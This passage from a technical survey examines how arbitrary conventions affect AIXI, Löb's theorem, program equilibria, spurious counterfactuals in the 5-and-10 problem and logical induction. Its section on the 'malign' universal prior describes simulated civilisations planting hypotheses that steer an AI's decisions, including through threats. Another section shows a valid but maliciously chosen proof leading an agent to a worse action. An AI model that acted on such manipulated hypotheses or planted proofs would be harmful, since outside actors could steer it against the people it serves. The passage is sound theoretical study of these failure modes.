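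*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a standard practice in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For every machine, AIXI gets the highest score on its own machine's measure, but the winning policies on two machines may do opposite things. The claim that AIXI is more intelligent than doing nothing fails for some machines.

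### Would requiring a short translator help?

Perhaps one could exclude bad machines by requiring short translators between them and some ordinary machine *U*. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths, where *K*(*U*) is the length of *U*'s shortest program for simulating itself:

| Prior | Bits needed to run *U* on the bad machine | Bits needed to run the bad machine on *U* |
|---|---|---|
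| Indifference, lifetime *m* | *m* | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) + a constant |
| Dogmatic, policy π | −log<sub>2</sub> ε, rounded up | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) + a constant |

The requirement would exclude the indifference prior for a lifetime of a million steps and Müller's bad machine, whose translator has to contain a million-bit string. But with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run *U* with only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction can also be short, because "always press left" and the number 0.01 have short descriptions and *K*(*U*) may be a few hundred bits on a compact machine. Translators between ordinary programming languages can take tens of thousands of bits, so a limit that rejected the dogmatic machine would also reject most of those languages.

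Even a limit of 3 bits would allow ε = 1/8, which is enough to hold the agent to any policy that it expects to earn more than an eighth of the maximum. A predictor could cancel a 3-bit bias with a few informative observations, but the agent receives none while it follows such a policy. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement merely moves the arbitrary choice to *U*.

### Where the prior washes out

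A threat about the future has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward. AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences when its horizon is one step, but it may fail when the horizon is longer. If π gets every third bit right and each correct bit earns a reward of 1, a dogmatic AIXI following π averages 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random.

The prior's influence also eventually disappears in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state, so hell is impossible. But this assumes that no mistake is permanent, which is hard to accept for an agent that could break itself or its surroundings.

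### Exploration and its costs

Elsewhere, the agent needs some reason to try actions that look bad under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero, whatever the reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call this weak asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero, and no deterministic policy achieves that in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that achieves it if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

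The button example shows why this works. The agent assigns the threat a probability of 99%, so a press that settled the question would yield about 0.08 bits of information on average. This amount is small, but it stays the same while the question is open because the probability doesn't change. An agent whose probability of exploring depends on expected information will therefore eventually press the right button.

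*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that plain random exploration gives nearly the same guarantee. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random one. With suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen positive number, whereas AIXI, like any deterministic policy, cannot guarantee a shortfall below 1/4. The main condition is that AIQI's prior gives some weight to the correct predictor of its own returns. The choice among such priors can affect how long AIQI takes to learn, but not how good it eventually becomes.

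A guarantee that an agent will eventually act optimally does not stop it from doing itself permanent harm first. Suppose an agent with two buttons acts at random 1% of the time. It will press the button it thinks is worse about once every 200 steps. If the threat is false, the agent soon finds out, but if it is true, the agent is soon in hell, where every policy earns zero. The guarantee still holds there, because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general version of this result. Except in environments that offer near-maximal rewards forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, so it ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

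One way to reduce the danger is to let somebody else explore. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. The expected number of steps mentors spend exploring in the first *T* steps is at most on the order of *T*<sup>2/3</sup> log *T*, so the fraction of steps spent this way shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. But the agent's performance guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true environment, so the reference machine still affects how strong the guarantee is.

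The choice of exploration reward also matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either play with a display of random digits and colours or inspect the machine, which turns off the display but reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Bonuses for rare or surprising observations favour playing, even though the agent learns nothing from the display. Total undiscounted information gain avoids this mistake when the set of environments is finite and the prior gives each one nonzero probability.

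### Agents inside their environments

Much of the work on universal agents since 2025 deals with a different problem, the assumption that AIXI stands outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that uses one universal distribution for both its actions and what it perceives. The paper proves that this version can fail to learn a trivial environment in which the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. The failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and it is unknown whether the agent would ever produce one.

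Universal distributions can leave some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, but whether to rescale is a matter of convention. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter consider interpreting the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. The same action can have different values under the two interpretations, so the agent's behavior can depend on which one is chosen as well as on the reference machine.

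*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives agents beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves. It proves that if these beliefs include the true universe, the agents come to play approximate best responses to their beliefs. The problem of the dogmatic prior remains, because a best response to false beliefs about untried actions can be a bad policy.

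### Is the universal prior malign?

Leike and Hutter had to design a bad machine. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may contain hostile hypotheses without anyone putting them there. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The universal prior ignores running time, so some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
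2. Some of these civilisations want to influence other universes. They work out that people elsewhere may use a universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They make some simple feature of their universe, such as one cell of a grid read at regular intervals, reproduce the data that those people have seen. A program that simulates their universe and prints this feature then looks like a successful hypothesis.
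4. When an important decision comes, they change the output to steer it.

The first step holds on every machine, since every universal prior gives such programs some weight. The fourth step doesn't depend much on the machine either, because a bound on total loss allows a hypothesis to predict perfectly for years and then fail once when it matters.

The weight these programs get depends on the machine. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world with rich behaviour, as a rough lower bound on the complexity of a universe with life. Programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between the shortest and the longest is 720 bits, or a factor of 2<sup>720</sup> in prior weight. Xu takes the lowest figure, arguing that a civilisation would concentrate on users whose reference machine makes its own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million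 and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine. Ignoring the others gives the civilisation an advantage of 20 to 30 bits in the ones it targets.

This step requires the civilisation to guess which machine the users chose. Xu therefore considers choosing the machine at random, for instance from precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. An unpredictable machine would then be safer than the kind of natural machine that Müller and others were looking for. Xu notes that the defence could fail if simulating history takes little computation or if the civilisations cooperate.

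In the exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objected that a simulated civilisation can't discover how its universe produces output. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Nothing inside the simulation depends on what these instructions do, so the inhabitants face 3<sup>80</sup> possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, however intelligent they are. Christiano replied that an honest hypothesis also needs a complicated rule, to pick out the readings of one particular camera on Earth, and that a civilisation can prepare for many output rules at once. The dispute is about which of the two descriptions is shorter, and neither side has calculated the lengths on any machine.

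Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, thought that the details of Solomonoff induction matter less than the form of the hypotheses. An AI whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations has to explain why it sees the world from one particular place. The hypothesis that someone is simulating the AI explains this more simply than the laws of physics do. If Kosoy is right, the problem would remain on most reference machines and could affect any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations of its own observations.

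In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to accept part of this, because Solomonoff induction does not expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the hostile universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain a civilisation that cares about other universes. The hypothesis of interference also becomes less probable whenever an important moment passes without interference. The discussion below the essay points out that threats may be an exception. A promise of reward loses credibility when the reward doesn't come, but a threat may remain credible for longer, because the punishment might only come if the agent disobeys. An agent that always obeyed would be in the same position as AIXI with a dogmatic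 prior, even if nobody had chosen its reference machine badly.

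## Do results about self-reference survive a change in how formulas and programs are written?

AIXI learns about its environment only from observations. An agent that can read another program's source code, or its own, can also try to prove what that program will do. The main theorems about such proofs rely on giving every formula a number, and some ways of doing this make the theorems false.

### Löb's theorem

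Kurt Gödel numbered formulas by giving each symbol a number and using these numbers as exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Swapping the two symbols' numbers gives 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup> = 300. Any rule that gives different formulas different numbers counts as a Gödel numbering.

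Let T be a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A provability predicate for T is a formula Pr(*x*) intended to mean that *x* is the number of a theorem of T. Let □P stand for Pr applied to the number of P, or roughly "P is provable". Logicians usually require a provability predicate to meet three conditions named after Martin Löb:

1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
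2. T proves that □P and □(P → Q) together imply □Q.
3. T proves that □P implies □□P.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The proof uses the Diagonal Lemma, which provides, for any formula A(*x*), a sentence L such that T proves that L is true if and only if A holds of L's number.

1. Choose L so that T proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. By the first two conditions, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
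3. The third condition gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □P, and therefore □L → P.
4. By step 1, □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It then proves □L by the first condition, and finally P.

If P is the false formula 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

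Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the agent needs T to prove □P → P for every claim P that the successor might rely on. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only when it already proves P. But the theorem helps other agents, because it lets two programs prove that they will cooperate with each other.

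### A numbering that makes consistency provable

Löb's conditions don't mention any particular numbering, but the choice of numbering can still affect whether Gödel's second theorem holds. In *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with Regard to Numberings*, Grabmayr (2020) gives an example that assigns even numbers to the theorems of T and odd numbers to all other expressions, and takes Pr(*x*) to be the formula "*x* is even".

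T can prove whether any given number is even, so it proves □P if P is a theorem and refutes □P otherwise. Löb's conditions then hold because anything that follows from theorems is a theorem, and because □P is a theorem whenever P is. But 0 = 1 has an odd number, so T proves ¬□(0 = 1). This sentence should express T's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem was supposed to show that T cannot prove it.

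Löb's proof fails at step 1 because the Diagonal Lemma is false for this numbering. If the lemma were true, there would be a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If G is a theorem, its number is even, so T proves both □G and ¬□G and is inconsistent. If G is not a theorem, its number is odd, so T proves ¬□G and therefore G, which contradicts the assumption that G is not a theorem.

The same trick works against Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. If the encoding assigns even numbers to all the true sentences and odd numbers to the false ones, the formula "*x* is even" defines truth.

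These numberings have the answer built into them, just as Müller's bad machine has a million-bit string built in. Computing a formula's number requires knowing whether the formula is a theorem, which no algorithm can decide in general. Grabmayr also constructs a less obvious numbering for certain theories. With it, an algorithm can find the number of a sum, an equation, a conjunction or a "for all" statement from the numbers of its parts, but no algorithm can do this for negation. Grabmayr's 2018 preprint of the same paper explains the difference. A conjunction is a theorem exactly when both its parts are, but knowing that P is not a theorem doesn't settle whether ¬P is one.

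### Is the restriction on numberings principled?

Grabmayr argues that an admissible numbering must be computable, meaning that one algorithm can tell whether a number stands for an expression, and another can take the numbers of any two strings of symbols and find the number of the string made by joining them. The even-odd numbering fails this test because the second algorithm cannot exist for it. The alphabet is finite, so with that algorithm one could find the number of any formula by joining its symbols one at a time, and then tell from that number whether the formula is a theorem. But no algorithm can decide this for every formula.

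Anatoly Mal'cev proved in 1961 that an algorithm can translate between any two admissible numberings. To translate a number, it builds strings under the first numbering until one has that number, then builds the same string under the second. T can verify each translation, so a provability predicate for one numbering can be converted into a predicate for the other, and T proves that the two consistency statements are equivalent. Gödel's second theorem holds for the standard numberings, so it holds for all admissible ones, and so does Löb's theorem.

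Grabmayr has a reason for requiring computable translation besides the proof's need for it. The question is what T can prove with its own resources, and a numbering that depends on facts T cannot prove adds to those resources. T should therefore be able to prove which numbers stand for expressions and how those expressions join, and theories of this kind can do so exactly when the two algorithms exist. Tarski's theorem is about what the language of arithmetic can define, so by the same reasoning the numbering only has to be definable in arithmetic, which allows a wider class of numberings.

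Grabmayr also declines to require monotonicity, the property that an expression's number is at least as large as those of its parts. The standard numberings are all monotonic, but Grabmayr finds no good conceptual reason to demand it, and some of the numberings that violate Gödel's theorem are monotonic too. Leaving it out makes the restriction look principled to me, because someone who was only trying to save the theorem could have required every customary property.

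The logician Albert Visser has doubted that mathematics can deal with "all reasonable choices", and in *The Second Incompleteness Theorem In General* (2020) he still holds that the phrase is not a mathematical quantifier. But Grabmayr doesn't need a full definition of "reasonable", because if every reasonable numbering is computable, a theorem about all computable numberings covers the reasonable ones.

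Results about self-reference can also depend on conventions other than numbering. Visser cites a formula that Solomon Feferman devised to describe the axioms of Peano arithmetic. When the consistency statement uses this formula, Peano arithmetic proves it. Requiring a numbering to be computable is also too weak a condition for some purposes. Grabmayr constructs a computable numbering under which an algorithm turns the number of P into the number of ¬P, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the algorithm always finishes. Versions of Löb's theorem that make a single claim about all formulas at once may therefore need a narrower class of numberings.

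### Other notations and literal self-reference

A numbering applies to formulas already written in some notation. The choice of notation usually doesn't matter, but it can affect whether a sentence about itself is true. "This sentence contains italics" is false in ordinary type and true in italics. *A Step Towards Absolute Versions of Metamathematical Results* (Grabmayr, 2023) extends the analysis to formulas written as strings, trees, sets or numbers. Some notations are deviant too, such as one in which the true sentences are exactly the strings of even length. Gödel's second theorem again holds for any notation in which algorithms can recognise formulas and build complex ones, including negations, from simpler ones. So does Alonzo Church's theorem that no algorithm can decide which sentences are logically valid. Tarski's theorem again needs only definability.

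Some results about self-reference depend more on the choice of numbering. The Diagonal Lemma provides a sentence that is provably equivalent to a claim about its own number, but the sentence need not contain a name for that number. In *Self-Reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2020) study numberings that make self-reference literal, meaning that for every formula A(*x*), some number *n* is the number of the sentence A(*n*).

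Whether such a numbering can be monotonic depends on how one writes numerals. Monotonicity requires each expression to have a larger number than any of its proper parts. The standard numeral for *n* is a 0 preceded by *n* copies of the successor symbol S, so 3 is SSS0. It is the last of *n* + 1 numerals, each contained in the next, so its Gödel number is at least *n*. A(*n*) contains this numeral, so its number must be greater than *n* and cannot be *n* itself. This argument fails for shorter numerals, similar to binary notation, and Grabmayr and Visser use them to construct computable, monotonic numberings with literal self-reference. They also show that certain theories of truth are consistent under some well-behaved numberings and inconsistent under others. Computability and monotonicity are therefore not enough to make every result about self-reference invariant.

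### Programs that read each other's source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the open-source version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

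*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and form an equilibrium. But if someone adds a comment to one copy or renames a variable in it, both defect because their texts no longer match, even though they still follow the same rule.

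Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if T proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem resolves the circle. For two identical copies, the argument set out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes like this:

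1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If T proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's source code, so T can prove it. In other words, T proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The paper assumes for the last step that T is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The step doesn't need this assumption, because FairBot cooperates whenever a proof exists. Soundness is needed to protect FairBot from exploitation, because it guarantees that an opponent will cooperate if T proves that it will.

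Two FairBots still cooperate if one is rewritten with different variable names, because the proof that they cooperate doesn't compare their source code. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. T can prove A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A by analysing the two programs. If T proves "A and B", it proves each part separately, so both programs cooperate. T can prove this implication, which is □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

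Even programs that work differently can cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. This program and a proof-based FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium.

FairBot's verdict can still change when the opponent's behaviour does not. Compare a program that always cooperates with one that cooperates if and only if T is consistent. T is consistent, so both cooperate with everyone. FairBot cooperates with the first but defects against the second, because by Gödel's second theorem T cannot prove that the second will cooperate. FairBot is invariant under rewritings that T can prove make no difference, which seems to be as much as one can ask of a program that relies on proofs. (Deciding whether two physical processes run the same algorithm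 is harder still, since they come without source code.)

Deviant numberings are not a problem here, because a program has to calculate the number of any code it reads and could not do that with the even-odd numbering.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot is an idealisation, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before defecting. Critch studies programs that consider only proofs of at most *k* characters. Löb's original proof doesn't carry over directly to this case, because each use of Löb's conditions can add to the length of the proofs. If P has a proof of *k* characters, T can also prove that such a proof exists, but this second proof may take more than *k* characters.

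Critch's version of the theorem concerns a series of statements P(*k*), one for each limit *k*. Suppose T proves that, for all large enough *k*, P(*k*) is true if it has a proof within a certain length, and suppose this length grows fast enough with *k*. Then T proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate even if their code differs, and both are ordinary programs that always finish.

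The threshold depends on details of the proof system that made no difference when proofs could have any length:

- the number of characters it takes to show that a given proof is valid
- the cost of combining two proofs into one
- the notation for numbers

The notation for numbers can be decisive. Suppose proofs are limited to *k* characters. If *k* can only be written as a 0 with *k* copies of S in front, writing it takes more than *k* characters, so no proof within the limit can mention *k*. In binary, *k* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* digits.

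The opponent's text also matters again, because a proof about a program has to describe that program. With a fixed limit on proof length, a long enough comment in the opponent's program could prevent cooperation. Critch deals with this by allowing longer proofs against longer programs.

Cooperation between bounded FairBots is therefore invariant only when their limits on proof length are high enough. If the shortest suitable proof took 800,000 characters in one proof system and 1.2 million in another, two FairBots with a limit of a million characters would cooperate in the first system and defect in the second. The order in which they search through proofs makes no difference, since FairBot needs only one proof of one statement, but it can change what an agent does if that agent acts on whichever proof it finds first.

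## Can the order of a list change what a reasoner believes or does?

An agent that compares several actions, unlike FairBot, needs a proof about each one, and the order in which it considers their possible results can decide what it does. Order can also affect the probability a reasoner gives to an unproved statement and the total value of an infinite list of payoffs.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars and wants as much money as it can get. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that makes such choices by proof, following a model by Vladimir Slepnev. UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates a choice by asking what follows if the agent's algorithm makes it. The agent knows its own source code and the rules of the game. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one for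 which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. An oracle determines whether each statement is provable, so no check goes on forever.

The rules are simple enough that the true payoffs are always provable. But a wrong payoff may be provable too, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take the 10, it also proves that the agent gets 0, or any other amount, if it takes the 10. Researchers call such statements spurious counterfactuals.

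Suppose the agent's list for the 5 begins with 5, and its list for the 10 begins with 0. Let P be the statement "the agent does not take the 10".

1. If P is provable, then every payoff for the 10 passes the check. The agent tries 0 first, so it stores 0.
2. For the 5, the agent tries 5 first. This follows from the rules, so it stores 5.
3. The agent therefore takes the 5, which makes P true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

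The agent takes the 5, even though every statement it relied on is true. If its list for the 10 begins with 10 instead, a proof of P would make it store 10 and take the 10, so P would be false. Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so it does not prove P, and the agent takes the 10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the action depends only on the true payoffs, the first payoff tried for each action, and, when there are ties, the numbering of the actions. The rest of each list is irrelevant because the agent can store a wrong payoff only for an action it provably doesn't take, and in that case the first payoff on the list has already passed.

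Say that one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the other's first-tried payoff. The agent never takes a dominated action, however much it pays. It takes the one action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates. Here is what this gives if the 5 is action 1, the 10 is action 2, and ties go to the higher number:

| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | What the agent takes |
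|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 5 | 10 | the 10 |
| 0 | 0 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 |

When both lists begin with 0, the agent takes the 10 only because of the tie-break. If someone swaps the numbers of the two actions and changes nothing else, it takes the 5.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If there is, it immediately takes that action, which makes the proof's conclusion false. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent cannot find spurious counterfactuals.

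In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent gets the same effect by first trying an infinite payoff for every action, or the highest possible payoff if there is one. No action can then dominate a better one, so the agent takes the best action regardless of how the rest of the list is ordered.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that this is the only safe order for an agent that doesn't know the true payoffs in advance. Suppose action A has the lowest first-tried payoff, 1,000, and action B has a true payoff of 2,000. B's first-tried payoff is no lower than A's, so B dominates, and the agent will never take A even if A's true payoff is a million. The argument works only if payoffs have no upper limit; otherwise, a few other orders can be safe too.

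Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

Later versions of the agent are written in modal logic, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator. A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that these versions don't need the repair. One such agent starts with the best payoff and checks each action in turn for a proof that it leads to that payoff. It acts on the first proof it finds, and moves on to the second-best payoff only if no action passes. Because the agent takes that action, the statement it proved is not vacuous,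 and soundness guarantees the payoff.

The order of the actions still affects what this agent can prove. If the 10 comes before the 5, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes the 10, and therefore that taking the 5 would pay 10. If the 5 comes first, it does not prove this. The agent takes the 10 in both cases, so the spurious statement does no harm. However, the payoffs must be ordered from best to worst, much as in Benson-Tilsen's theorem.

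### Valid proofs that mislead

An agent may also get its proofs from an outside source, and checking that they are valid does not make them safe to act on. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate search program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself.

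One action again yields 5 and the other 10. The search program looks for a proof of X, the statement that taking the 5 yields 5 and not taking it yields at most 5. If X is provable, the program finds the proof and the agent takes the 5. X is then true, because the agent doesn't turn down the 5 and the second half holds vacuously. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent takes the 5.

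Slepnev's search program is malicious by design, but a search program could also misbehave by accident. Suppose the game runs a long computation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof that the 10 is best has to follow that computation, while the proof of X can ignore it and may be much shorter. A program that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the proof of X first. If the long computation led to a payoff of 0 instead, an agent using the same program might take the right action for the wrong reason.

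### Logical induction

These agents distinguish only between statements with a proof and statements without one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines logical induction in terms of a market. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

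A *trader* is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise there might be no stable price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem appears, gain 50 cents a day forever. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

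Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for building a logical inductor. It lists all the polynomial-time traders and lets one more of them join each day. It runs each trader with every whole-number budget, and gives the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. It then searches for prices at which all the traders together can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, so their total gain never reaches 1 dollar. A trader's place in the list therefore affects its weight in the same way as a program's length does in the universal prior. Moving a trader from 100th place to first multiplies its weight by 2<sup>99</sup>.

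### What holds for every logical inductor

Many of the results follow from the definition alone, so they hold however one lists the traders:

- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.
- In the limit, the prices are consistent probabilities. Theorems have a price of 1 and sentences that the axioms refute have a price of 0.
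- Prices outpace proofs. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if its proof will not appear until long afterwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that checking the *n*th theorem on day *n* is an arbitrary choice, but the result doesn't depend on it. The odd-numbered and even-numbered theorems each form an efficient sequence, so the inductor also learns to keep up with two theorems a day. The same argument works for any polynomial schedule.

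The algorithm also doesn't need the meanings of the sentences. It can run on just a stream of facts such as "sentence 8517 is false".

### What depends on the listing

None of these theorems restricts the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. One could set every price in a logical inductor to zero for the first million days, and it would still be a logical inductor.

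The time the prices take to become accurate also has no computable limit. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. The same program could identify non-theorems, because their prices would eventually fall outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. It could therefore be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible.

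Inductors can assign different limiting prices to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price of such a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, and at least *C* × 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is a version of the sentence's Kolmogorov complexity and *C* is a positive constant. Changing the reference machine only changes the constant. But this lower bound and a corresponding upper bound leave a wide range of possible prices.

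Renaming symbols is enough to make two logical inductors disagree. Suppose the language contains symbols *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>3</sub> and so on, which stand for unknown facts and appear in no axiom or published theorem. Take any logical inductor and use its prices to define a second market. The second market's price for *b*<sub>1</sub> is the first market's price for "*b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>", its price for *b*<sub>2</sub> is the first market's price for *b*<sub>3</sub>, and so on, with compound sentences translated in the same way. Any trader that exploited the second market could exploit the first by translating its orders, so the second market is also a logical inductor.

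The first market must give "*b*<sub>1</sub> but not *b*<sub>2</sub>" a limiting price above zero, because the axioms don't refute it. Its limit for "*b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>" is therefore lower than its limit for *b*<sub>1</sub>. If those limits are 1/4 and 1/2, the two inductors' probabilities for *b*<sub>1</sub> will converge to 1/4 and 1/2, and proving more theorems won't make them agree. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues settles on one number for *b*<sub>1</sub>, but that number depends on how the algorithm lists traders and theorems and on the order in which it searches for prices.

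A bad listing can also affect what an agent does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with another version of the 5-and-10 problem. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the payoff will be low if the agent takes the 10. The agent then takes the 5, so the bet is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can place the same bet the next day, and no other trader has enough wealth to correct the price. The agent may go on taking the 5 forever, even though the market is a logical inductor. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in much the same way.

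Random exploration helps here too. If the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε, it learns to take the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of cases. But exploring can be dangerous, and a random action may not show what would happen if the agent chose that action deliberately. For instance, if someone rewards the agent for being predictable, a random choice reveals little about the value of a predictable one. A commenter suggests instead making the prices follow the rules of Boolean logic and giving everything already proved a probability of 1. This solves the simple problem, but not cases where the payoffs are too hard to prove, which are the cases that need induction.

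### Averaging logical inductors

A weighted average of universal priors is another universal prior. Sam Eisenstat asked whether logical inductors behave the same way, and *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers that they do not. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any logical inductor, and for each day consider a sentence that says "this inductor's price for me today is below 50 cents". The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents.
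2. Build a second inductor from traders with enough time to calculate the first one's prices. Its price for each sentence approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
3. The average of the two prices is therefore close to 3/4 for the true sentences and 1/4 for the false ones.
4. A simple trader can buy when the average is near 3/4, sell when it is near 1/4, and wait for each sentence to be settled before trading again. It gains about 25 cents each time, so it exploits the averaged market.

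The average can be used to tell which sentences are true, but its prices don't reflect this, so averaging is not a general way to remove the effect of an arbitrary listing. But the two inductors in the proof have very different computing power, and the essay leaves open whether averaging would work for inductors that can see each other's prices.

### The Pasadena game

Order can matter even when every probability and payoff is known. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, describe a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the payoff is 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* dollars. The player wins this amount if *n* is odd and loses it if *n* is even. The chance of stopping on toss *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so each possible outcome contributes 1/*n* or −1/*n* to the expected payoff. In the order of the tosses, the sum is

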